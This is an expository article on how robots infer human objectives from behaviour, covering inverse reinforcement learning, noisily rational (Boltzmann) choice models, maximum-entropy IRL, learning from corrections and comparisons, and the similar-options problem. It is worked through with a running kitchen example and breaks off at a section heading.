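# Inferring what people want from how they act: models of human choice and theory of mind in robotics

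## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

A robot that works among people often needs to know what they want, and much of the evidence is in how they act, such as when a driver brakes or which cupboard someone goes to at home. Researchers in robotics, machine learning, economics and cognitive science have all studied how to infer the objective behind such behaviour. The best-known engineering version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Arora and Doshi (2018) define as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify them by hand. In the journal version of the same survey, Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of a freeway entry ramp, where recorded car trajectories could be used to infer a typical driver's preferences for safety and speed during a difficult merge.

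The trouble is that people do not turn what they want into actions perfectly. Take a kitchen with two cupboards, the near one holding tea and the far one coffee. A person comes in, opens the near cupboard, looks inside, and walks on to the far one, while a robot watches. At least four accounts fit what the robot saw:

- She wanted coffee, knew where it was, and pulled the wrong door by a slip, so her objective is coffee and the near cupboard has no bearing on it.
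- She wanted coffee but misremembered where it was, so her objective is still coffee, and a label on the door would help her.
- She had planned on tea, because coffee keeps her awake, and gave in at the last moment, so her objective is arguably tea, and a robot that brews coffee for her every morning does her no favour.
- She wants no drink at all and is showing the robot where things go, so her objective is a robot that knows the kitchen.

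To choose among these accounts the robot needs some assumption about how wants lead to actions.

### Objectives, policies and planners

Researchers usually describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, define one by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. In the kitchen, a state records where the person stands, which doors are open and what she holds. Her actions are to step, open or take. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and "Markov" means that this chance depends on nothing earlier than s and a. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value.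 An agent that plans perfectly picks actions to maximise the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here R is the reward function, or objective, which scores states or actions by how much the person wants them. A policy is a rule that gives the action taken, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The planner is the mapping from a reward function to a policy, and it includes all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. If a person who wants coffee is well-informed and plans perfectly, they walk straight to the far cupboard, while a forgetful person with the same wish takes a detour. The robot cannot see the person's planner, so it has to assume one, and this assumed planner is its human model.

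*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of human model. A forward model predicts behaviour from a person's beliefs, goals and desires, and an inverse model infers them from behaviour. The inverse model depends on a forward one, because the robot cannot judge how well "she wants coffee" explains the detour without some idea of what people who want coffee tend to do.

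People solve the inverse problem all the time. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the capacity to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. Ho and Griffiths treat it as a problem of inferring hidden mental states from a small amount of the behaviour they produce. For machines, Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, emphasises explanation most. Software that extrapolates a pedestrian's path may predict the next few steps well without explaining why the pedestrian takes them. In the kitchen, such software could predict the walk to the far cupboard without helping the robot decide whether to buy tea.

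### Bayes' rule for a reward

The usual way to run a human model backwards is Bayes' rule. Write D for the observed behaviour, a list of states and the actions that the person took in them. Then

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the prior, the probability the robot assigned to the reward function R before observing the behavior D. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability after observing it. P(D) does not depend on R and only makes the probabilities sum to one. The human model determines the likelihood P(D | R), the probability that a person with objective R would have behaved this way. If the model turns R into a policy π, and each choice depends only on the current state, the likelihood is proportional to the product of π(a | s) over the observed state-action pairs. The likelihood also includes the transition probabilities, but these are the same for every R and cancel.

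Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can model the person as approximately rational, rational except for occasional lapses, or irrational in some specific way. Each assumption gives a different likelihood function, but the rest of the method stays the same. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) makes the same division using two priors, one over reward functions and one over policies given the reward function. The second prior is a human model that includes uncertainty about how the person plans, and the likelihood averages over the policies it allows.

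A made-up example shows how much the result depends on this term. Suppose the robot initially gives tea and coffee equal probability. In its human model, people go where they mean to go, apart from rare slips, so a person who wants coffee makes the detour to the coffee 5 times in 100 and a person who wants tea makes it once in 100. Bayes' rule then gives coffee a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 83%. Now suppose the model allows for temptation, so that a person whose objective is tea makes the detour 20 times in 100. With the same prior and the same behaviour, the probability of coffee drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

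Applying the formula can take a lot of computation. In the original Bayesian algorithm, as Bajgar and colleagues describe it, each step proposes a reward function, solves the whole planning problem for it, and only then checks the result against the behaviour, perhaps thousands of times. Their own method, ValueWalk, instead proposes the long-run value of each action and recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted value of whatever comes next, which takes far less computation. This works because their human model depends on the reward only through those long-run values. Bayes' rule for rewards is still in use. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from it and uses the uncertainty in the posterior to decide where the expert should begin the next demonstration.

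### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

The idea is older than robotics. Economists infer what people prefer from what they choose, and call this revealed preference. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences of decisions, in which an early step, such as opening a cupboard, may make sense only because of a later one.

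Control theorists came to the question separately. Cao and colleagues trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone observing an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the cost function it minimises. In the 1970s economists worked on inferring utility functions from observations, first for choices with immediate outcomes and then, in Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of labour demand, for choices that unfold over time.

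Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its standard form in machine learning, which is to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process (MDP). They wanted to use this to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal, then derived algorithms for when the observer knows the whole policy and for the more realistic case of having only a finite set of trajectories.

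Their characterisation is worth writing out. A policy is optimal when, in every state, the action it prescribes has a long-run value at least as high as that of any other action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate this for rewards attached to states. With Pₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a, P_π for the table under the policy, and I for the identity matrix, the condition is

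(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of following the policy from each state. The difference in front of it compares where the policy leads next with where action a would have led. Because the condition is linear in R, the rewards that satisfy it form a region with flat sides, and the true reward is one point in that region.

### Why flawless behaviour still leaves the reward open

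Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all their algorithms. It arises even when the person never makes mistakes, so it is separate from the ambiguity that human irrationality adds. Amin and Singh group its causes into three categories.

A constant reward is consistent with any behavior. If a person values all states equally, every policy is optimal for her, including the one the robot saw, so the robot can't rule this reward out however long it watches. Cao and colleagues mention another candidate that is nearly as uninformative, a reward that is positive for each action the person took and zero for any other.

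Rescaling is the mildest of the three. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes no choice in any environment. Amin and Singh regard rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same objective in different units. A robot that serves one person can ignore the difference.

The damaging ambiguity concerns what a person would want in situations the robot has never seen. Amin and Singh draw a grid of squares in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations fit the same paths. The experimenter has to move the walls to find out that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. Similarly, if the woman in the kitchen did want coffee,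 the robot can't tell from her walk whether she would accept tea if the coffee had run out.

Longer observation does not remove the ambiguity either. Cao and colleagues assume the observer fully knows the policy and the transition probabilities, and study an agent that randomises among actions in a way the observer understands. With n states and k actions, the reward function contains n × k unknown numbers. The policy's probabilities in each state must sum to one, so it provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n degrees of freedom in the reward function.

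Observing an agent in more varied conditions does help. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can change the environment freely. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by direct comparisons. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst, and narrows down the odds at which the agent switches. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Amin and Singh concede that this much control is unrealistic, and in simulation they let the experimenter only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. Even with the best single maze, the estimated reward for some square was off by more than 5, on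 a scale where the top reward was 10. All of these results assume that the agent always chooses optimally according to its own reward.

Where such experiments are out of reach, a robot can use some rule to pick one reward from the region, or it can keep all of them. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This rule is convenient for computation, but what the person actually wants may not fit it. The Bayesian approach keeps a probability for every candidate, which better represents the robot's uncertainty. But two rewards that lead to the same policy under the human model have the same likelihood, so their relative odds remain the same as in the prior.

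### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

A robot that only had to reproduce the person's behaviour in the same kitchen could skip the reward and learn the policy directly from pairs of situation and action, which researchers call behavioural cloning. Bajgar and colleagues note that cloning needs less computation than IRL, which usually also needs access to the environment or a model of it. But all of cloning's examples come from situations that the expert got into, so a robot that drifts into other situations has little to guide it.

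If the tea and coffee are swapped, a robot that has copied the person's walk will go to the far cupboard and come back with tea. It will also have copied her pointless stop at the near cupboard. A household robot has no use for a drink of its own. To help her, it has to do something she did not do, such as having the coffee ready or telling her it has moved, and for that it needs to know what she wanted.

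The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about forecasting. He argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a model fitted to the old rules fails when economic policy changes. Cao and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires knowing the specific rewards people face, not just any rewards consistent with their past behaviour. Ambiguity about the rewards therefore undermines the predictions that are the reason for inferring them.

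Inferring rewards from behavior also has a practical motive. Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe that specifying a reward function that captures the goal of a task is often easier than spelling out the steps. For some tasks, even the reward is hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving as an example, because few people could state exactly how a driver should trade one consideration against another. They let an expert demonstrate the task and assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

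### What a useful model of a person has to do

The discussion so far has taken the human model as given. Ho and Griffiths propose two criteria for judging such a model from an engineer's perspective. It should be accurate, meaning that it predicts well what people do in the situation at hand, and generalisable, meaning that the engineer can apply it wherever a prediction is needed. A robot that infers objectives needs both, because an inaccurate model makes the likelihood wrong and a narrow one stops working when the kitchen changes.

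On their account, theories of choice have historically improved on one criterion by doing worse on the other. Expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a number to each outcome and picks the option with the highest average, makes a prediction for any situation, but it is false as a description of people. From the 1970s, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented the shortcuts people use instead and the errors that result. The resulting catalogue describes individual cases more accurately, but it is hard to predict which shortcut will dominate in a new setting.

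The cognitive scientists Ho and Griffiths report that engineers regularly ask them for the most up-to-date model of human behaviour, in a format that fits into a control system. In 2021 they answered that no such model existed. They write that interactive systems commonly use a model of a rational person instead, with some allowance for randomness.

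## The noisily rational person

The usual allowance for randomness is a rule under which people choose better options more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. Suppose a person with reward function R picks one option from a set, and let v(c) be the value of option c to her. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after a formula of the same form in statistical physics, gives option c the probability

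P(c | R) = exp(β v(c)) / Σ exp(β v(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. Only differences in value count. The odds of her choosing a over b are exp(β(v(a) − v(b))) to 1, so each extra unit of value multiplies the odds by the same factor.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. A negative β describes someone who favours bad options, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call anti-rational. The meaning of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a value such as β = 1 can be interpreted only when that scale is known.

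### One cupboard and three values of β

The woman in the kitchen first opened the near cupboard, where the tea is. Suppose that opening the right cupboard is worth 2 more to her than opening the wrong one, whichever drink she wants, and that the robot starts with equal probabilities for tea and coffee. If she wants tea, she opens the near cupboard with probability exp(2β) / (1 + exp(2β)). If she wants coffee, she does so with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2β)). These two probabilities add up to 1, so by Bayes' rule the first is also the posterior probability that she wants tea. This posterior is 0.62 at β = 0.25, 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.998 at β = 3.

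So β also controls how much the robot concludes from a single action. Each independent opening adds 2β to the log-odds of tea, so a robot assuming β = 0.25 needs four openings to become as confident as a robot assuming β = 1 is after one. If she wanted coffee but opened the wrong door by mistake, the robot with β = 3 now puts the odds at about 400 to 1 in favor of tea.

A robot can also learn more from noisy choices than from flawless ones. A person who always opens the better cupboard reveals only which one is better. If she opens it on 88 mornings out of 100, the robot can infer a value gap of about 2/β, provided it knows β and the formula is right.

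### Four derivations of the formula

Psychologists and economists used the formula long before roboticists did. They call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule, after work that Roger Shepard published in 1957 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959 (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*).

Luce's axiom is that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. If a person picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, she still does so when juice is available. Let w(c) be the number of times she picks c for each time she picks a fixed reference option. Under this axiom, the same weights apply in every set of options, and probabilities must sum to 1, so P(c) = w(c) / Σ w(c′). Because w(c) is positive, one can write it as exp(β v(c)), which gives the formula. At this point v is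 only notation. Roboticists add the assumption that v is the option's value under the person's reward function. The axiom fails when some of the options are near-copies of each other.

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden reached the same probabilities by way of a person who always takes what looks best at the moment of choice. An option looks as good as its value v(c) plus a random error, and she draws the errors independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which an error falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). With two options, she picks a whenever the error on b exceeds the error on a by less than v(a) − v(b). The difference between two such errors follows a logistic curve, so

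P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v(a) − v(b)))),

which is the Boltzmann formula for two options, and the calculation extends to any number. At β = 1 the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.3, against the gap of 2 between the cupboards. Errors from an ordinary bell curve would give similar but not identical probabilities, so the Gumbel distribution is partly a convenience. The stronger assumption is that the errors on different options are independent and equally large.

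Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming the robot knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many distributions over her choices fit that fact. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the one with the largest entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), so as to add no further information. Adding the constraint with a multiplier β and setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives log p(c) = β v(c) + a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. β is the number that makes the average shortfall equal ε. In the cupboard example, a shortfall of 0.24 corresponds to β = 1, and one of 0.76 to β = 0.25.

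Jeon and colleagues describe this person as a satisficer, Herbert Simon's term for someone who settles for an option that is good enough, and conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. That holds for their version, in which "good enough" refers to an average, but not for someone who takes the first option above a threshold. She would never knowingly take an option below that threshold, while the Boltzmann formula gives even terrible options some probability.

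Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) start instead from a person for whom thinking is costly. In the summary that Cundy and Filan (2018) give in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, she trades the reward she gains against the effort of moving from her initial choice probabilities p₀ to better ones p. The effort grows with the relative entropy between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. She therefore maximises

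Σ p(c) v(c) − (1/β) Σ p(c) log(p(c) / p₀(c)),

and the solution is p(c) proportional to p₀(c) exp(β v(c)). If she starts out indifferent, p₀ is the same for every option and cancels, which leaves the Boltzmann formula. A high β then means that thinking is cheap for her. An uneven p₀ would describe habits, and the usual formula leaves them out.

The derivations give the same probabilities but explain unlikely choices differently, which matters for a robot meant to help. If choices are noisy because thinking takes effort, a person who opens the wrong cupboard has made a mistake and would probably welcome a label on the door. In McFadden's economics, the random term also covers whatever the analyst failed to observe, so she may have had a good reason to open that cupboard. The maximum-entropy argument describes only the robot's ignorance and doesn't explain her choice.

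### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the formula the likelihood in Bayes' rule for rewards. The options are the actions available in a state, and the value of an action is Q*(s, a), the discounted reward that the expert can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Each observed pair of state and action contributes to the likelihood a factor

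exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)).

Ramachandran and Amir write α for β and describe it as the observer's confidence in the expert. They assume that the expert is pursuing reward rather than exploring, and that her policy stays the same over time, which lets them multiply the factors.

The sampling algorithm PolicyWalk takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions. It keeps the current optimal policy in memory so that it doesn't have to plan from scratch for every candidate reward. When a step to a neighbouring reward function makes that policy suboptimal, a few rounds of planning usually make it optimal again. The sums in the denominators also depend on the reward function. The proof that the walk converges quickly treats them as constant, but a program that samples from the exact posterior has to recompute them.

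Once the robot has the posterior, it must choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a given environment, the policy with the highest expected value is the one that is optimal for the mean reward function under the posterior. This is because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert was a learning program that they stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both experts, the method estimated the true reward more closely than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the resulting policies lost less value. Neither expert chose by the Boltzmann formula, so the method worked despite at least these two departures from it, although both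 experts' behaviour was fairly close to optimal.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the formula to whole paths instead of single actions. They describe a path by a list of feature counts f, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·f. Of all the distributions over paths whose average feature counts match those of the demonstrations, they take the one with the largest entropy. Where actions have certain outcomes, it is

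P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z,

with Z the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. There is no separate β because the overall size of the weights θ does the same work.

The algorithm finds the weights θ that maximise the probability of the demonstrated paths. The gradient is the difference between the feature counts in the demonstrations and those expected under the current weights. If drivers make fewer hard left turns than the current weights imply, the algorithm lowers the weight on hard left turns, and it stops adjusting when the counts agree. A city has too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the expected counts with one sweep backwards from the possible end states and one forwards from the start.

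Applying the formula to paths gives different probabilities from applying it to actions, even when all the rewards are equal. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model of Ramachandran and Amir splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route with its own first turn gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The split is different on the return trip from B to A, although the roads and the driver's preferences are the same. An observer who uses the action model may therefore infer a preference that comes only from the layout of the junctions.

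Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they tracked for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the route for the other 7,403 from the start and destination. The most likely route under the path model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over the action model is small, but the two models differed more in the probability they gave the driven route. The average log probability was −6.85 under the path model and −7.91 under the action model. If the logarithms are natural, the path model gave the driven route nearly three times as much probability on a typical trip.

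The road network suited the method because a turn leads where the driver expects. Where outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. It weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow, which favours gambles. Given a choice between a sure reward of 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0, the approximation predicts that the person will gamble about 79% of the time, even though both options have the same average reward. A robot using it could mistake a cautious person for one who dislikes whatever the gamble offers.

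### Corrections, comparisons and the off switch

People also reveal what they want without performing a task, such as by pushing a robot's arm aside, picking the better of two proposed motions or hitting the off switch. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as noisily rational choices. To interpret such behaviour, the designer specifies a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function maps each option to a robot trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories, because the reward function can score only trajectories. The value of an option is the expected reward of its trajectory, and the Boltzmann formula applies as before.

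| What the person does | Choice set | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every displacement she could have applied | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or do nothing | Staying put from that moment, or carrying on as planned |
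| Gives an instruction | The instructions she might have given | Any trajectory that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

Suppose the robot is carrying a mug along a counter, 10 cm from a row of glasses, following a plan of five points. At the middle point the woman corrects it by pushing the arm 10 cm away from the glasses. Taken literally, the push changes only that point, but the grounding function finds the path closest to the original that passes through the new point and keeps the same start and finish. Its measure of closeness ties neighbouring points together. If the measure penalises differences in displacement between neighbours, the five points move by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 cm, and the clearance summed over them rises from 50 to 70 cm.

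Suppose the choice set contains only this push, an equal push towards the glasses, and no push. The robot considers two reward functions. Under the first, she cares about clearance, and the three options are worth 1, −1 and 0. Under the second, she cares only about a direct path, so either push is worth −1 and no push is worth 0. With β = 1, the push away from the glasses has a probability of 0.67 under the first and 0.21 under the second. If the robot started with equal probabilities, it now assigns about 76% to the first, and it should keep its distance from glasses on later trips too.

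Pressing the off switch is also a choice. The woman chose a robot that stands still over one that carries on, so whatever the robot was about to do probably has a lower reward than doing nothing. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to the state of a room before the robot arrives. If a carpet lies across the shortest route and nobody has walked on it, people have presumably been avoiding it on purpose.

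When β is very large, every choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as any other in the set, as in Ng and Russell's characterisation of optimal policies. Jeon and colleagues used such constraints to simulate a robot that could ask for either demonstrations or comparisons in a grid world. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Because the simulated people never made mistakes, the result shows how much each kind of feedback can convey but doesn't test how well real people give it.

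The model's weak point is the choice set. In a comparison, the robot shows the person both options, but when she pushes the robot or demonstrates a task, the designer has to guess which options she considered. She may have wanted to lift the arm over the glasses but been unable to reach high enough. If the choice set includes the lift, the robot wrongly concludes that she preferred the sideways path.

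### What goes in the exponent

The formula doesn't specify what v measures. Ramachandran and Amir use the long-run value of an action, and Ziebart and colleagues use the total reward of a path. The long-run value has two versions. Q* describes a person who may make a mistake now but expects to act perfectly from the next step on. Cundy and Filan use a self-consistent alternative, in which the person expects to keep choosing noisily. A path along a cliff edge is worth less to someone who knows she sometimes stumbles, so the same detour can have different interpretations under the two versions.

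Comparisons raise the issue most sharply, because people usually compare short segments of behaviour and not finished tasks. The common choice for v is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of optimal ones:

regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a)),

where V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and the sum runs over the states and actions in the segment. The person tends to prefer the segment with less regret.

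Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, illustrate the difference with a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either. Their regrets are 0 and 4, and with β = 1 the regret model predicts a 98% probability that the person prefers the better segment. The 2022 paper compares a segment in which a car speeds towards a brick wall with one in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because it ends just before the car hits the wall.

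To find out which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error on held-out answers, measured as the negative log probability of the answer, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret describes the answers better than partial return, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

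The choice of model mattered more for the rewards that the researchers then inferred. With many preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with few, the regret model succeeded more often. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve partial return's performance, and without that batch partial return led to worse than random driving. One cause is that adding a constant to every reward leaves comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged under partial return. With a reward of −1 per step, the best plan is to reach the goal quickly, and with +1 per step it is never to arrive, yet partial return predicts the same answers for both. The regret model predicts different answers, and Knox and colleagues prove that under this model unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the right optimal policies. This guarantee covers only the environment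 in which people made the comparisons, not a rearranged one.

Both models keep the exponential form, so the experiment compares candidates for v without testing the formula itself. It also cannot separate regret from the change in expected return, which credits a segment for where it ended up. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that the two coincide when every action has a certain outcome, as in the delivery game. They differ when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, for example, is a bad decision with a good outcome. The delivery data therefore cannot show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes.

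The answer may also depend on how one asks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues brought people's answers close to either partial return or regret by showing them the computed quantity or training them to use it. Rewording the question alone helped only for some models and settings, and people trained in one task did not reliably apply the model in a new one, perhaps because of fatigue.

The 2023 paper offers an explanation for why systems built on partial return work even if people compare by regret. A program that fits such comparisons while assuming partial return learns the negative of each action's regret and treats it as a reward. An optimal action then scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises these scores still behaves optimally. With finite data, however, the learned scores contain errors, and an agent may, for example, go round in circles if some loop has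 a positive total by mistake. The scores also measure how good a decision was in that environment, not what the person wants, so a robot's learned scores may no longer hold after someone rearranges the kitchen.

### The model in recent robotics

Two recent papers still treat noisy rationality as the established assumption, then modify how they use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the version with partial return the most common model for learning from comparisons. To learn from demonstrations, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use the Boltzmann formula over whole trajectories to teach a Franka robot arm to move objects on a table.

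Merker and colleagues replace the single β with a separate rationality parameter βᵢ for each feature i. A person who guides the arm while it carries a cup, for example, may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to its distance from a laptop. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ fᵢ), where θᵢ is the weight the person puts on the feature and fᵢ is its total along the trajectory. Only the product βᵢθᵢ enters the formula, so if the distance to the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about it or wasn't attending to it, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't help. Their robot therefore looks for features that vary in this way, tells the person which ones they are, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In a study with real users, people who heard such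 an explanation gave more informative demonstrations than people who had no guidance or who only watched the robot perform.

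## Similar options and persistent habits

The Boltzmann formula contains two assumptions that fail in everyday situations, and researchers have proposed a repair for each. The first is that every option counts as a separate alternative, even if it is nearly identical to another. The second is that, once the reward function is fixed, each choice is independent of the person's earlier choices.

### Red buses and blue buses

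Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two options never depend on what else is on offer. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* illustrates the problem with a traveller who can drive or take a bus. Both take equally long, and she cares only about travel time, so the formula gives each a probability of 50%. If the bus company runs red buses and blue buses that differ only in colour, there are three options of equal value, and the car's probability drops to 33%. With ten colours of bus it would be 9%. One would expect the car to stay at 50% and the buses to divide the rest. Changing β doesn't help, because options of equal value get equal probabilities at every β.

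The fault lies in McFadden's assumption that a traveller's random errors for each option are independent. Whatever puts her off the red bus, such as a wet walk to the stop, also puts her off the blue one. Nested logit, the usual fix in transport economics, lets the options in a group share part of their error, but the analyst must choose the groups.

The economist Gerard Debreu anticipated the problem in 1960, as Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) recount in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*. In their version, a person offered one bus and one train takes the bus 60% of the time. With three buses, the Boltzmann formula predicts that the train's share falls from 40% to 18%. Under their own attribute rule, the person first chooses an attribute, such as "bus", and then an option that has it, so the train keeps its 40% and each bus gets 20%. Gul and colleagues add that physical likeness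 can't determine which options count as duplicates, because a red bus and a blue bus are different options to a traveller who cares about colour.

The same flaw affects language models that learn from human choices. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), each possible message is a guess at a person's favourite pet, and "dog" and "cat" are equally likely to be right. Adding "feline" as a third message lowers the predicted probability of "dog" from one half to one third, although preferences have not changed.

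### Countless paths around one obstacle

A transport planner can list the available buses, but paths through space vary continuously, so each path has a continuum of near-copies. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out that some paths have many more near-copies than others. A path has few if it passes through a narrow gap between obstacles or runs close to the limits of a robot arm's joints.

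Suppose the woman in the kitchen carries a tray around a table. The window side has room for one path, and the other side has room for nine nearly identical paths. If she likes both sides equally, the Boltzmann formula gives the window side a probability of only 10%.

The miscount also distorts what the robot infers. Suppose β = 1 and the robot is judging whether she is indifferent between the sides or values the side she took by 1 more. A trip past the window multiplies the odds of a preference by 2.3, while a trip on the other side multiplies them by only 1.07, entirely because of where the furniture stands. The robot therefore learns almost nothing from a trip on the other side.

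Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), adapts the attribute rule to paths by dividing each path's weight by the number of paths like it:

P(ξ) is proportional to exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here ξ is a path, R(ξ) is its total reward, and the sum runs over every path ξ′ in the choice set, including ξ itself. The similarity s(ξ, ξ′) is highest when the two paths have the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features differ more. In the kitchen, the denominator for each of the nine paths is about nine times the one for the window path. The nine paths therefore count together as one option, and each side gets 50%. A trip on either side multiplies the odds of a preference for that side by about 1.5.

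The width of the bell curve determines how alike two paths must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues set it automatically from a sample of paths. If the curve is so narrow that no two paths count as similar, or so wide that all of them do, every denominator is the same and the model reduces to the Boltzmann formula.

To compare the models with real choices, Bobu and colleagues first measured how much people liked each path. They showed an online control group a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two mirror-image paths of equal length around it, and 47.5% chose the left one. Another group saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right, each as long as the original. Given the control group's answers, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 23% of this group will go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction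 but not from the LESS one. But the group had only 37 people, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and a milder discount for similarity would fit as well. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicts.

### What LESS changes in the inferred reward

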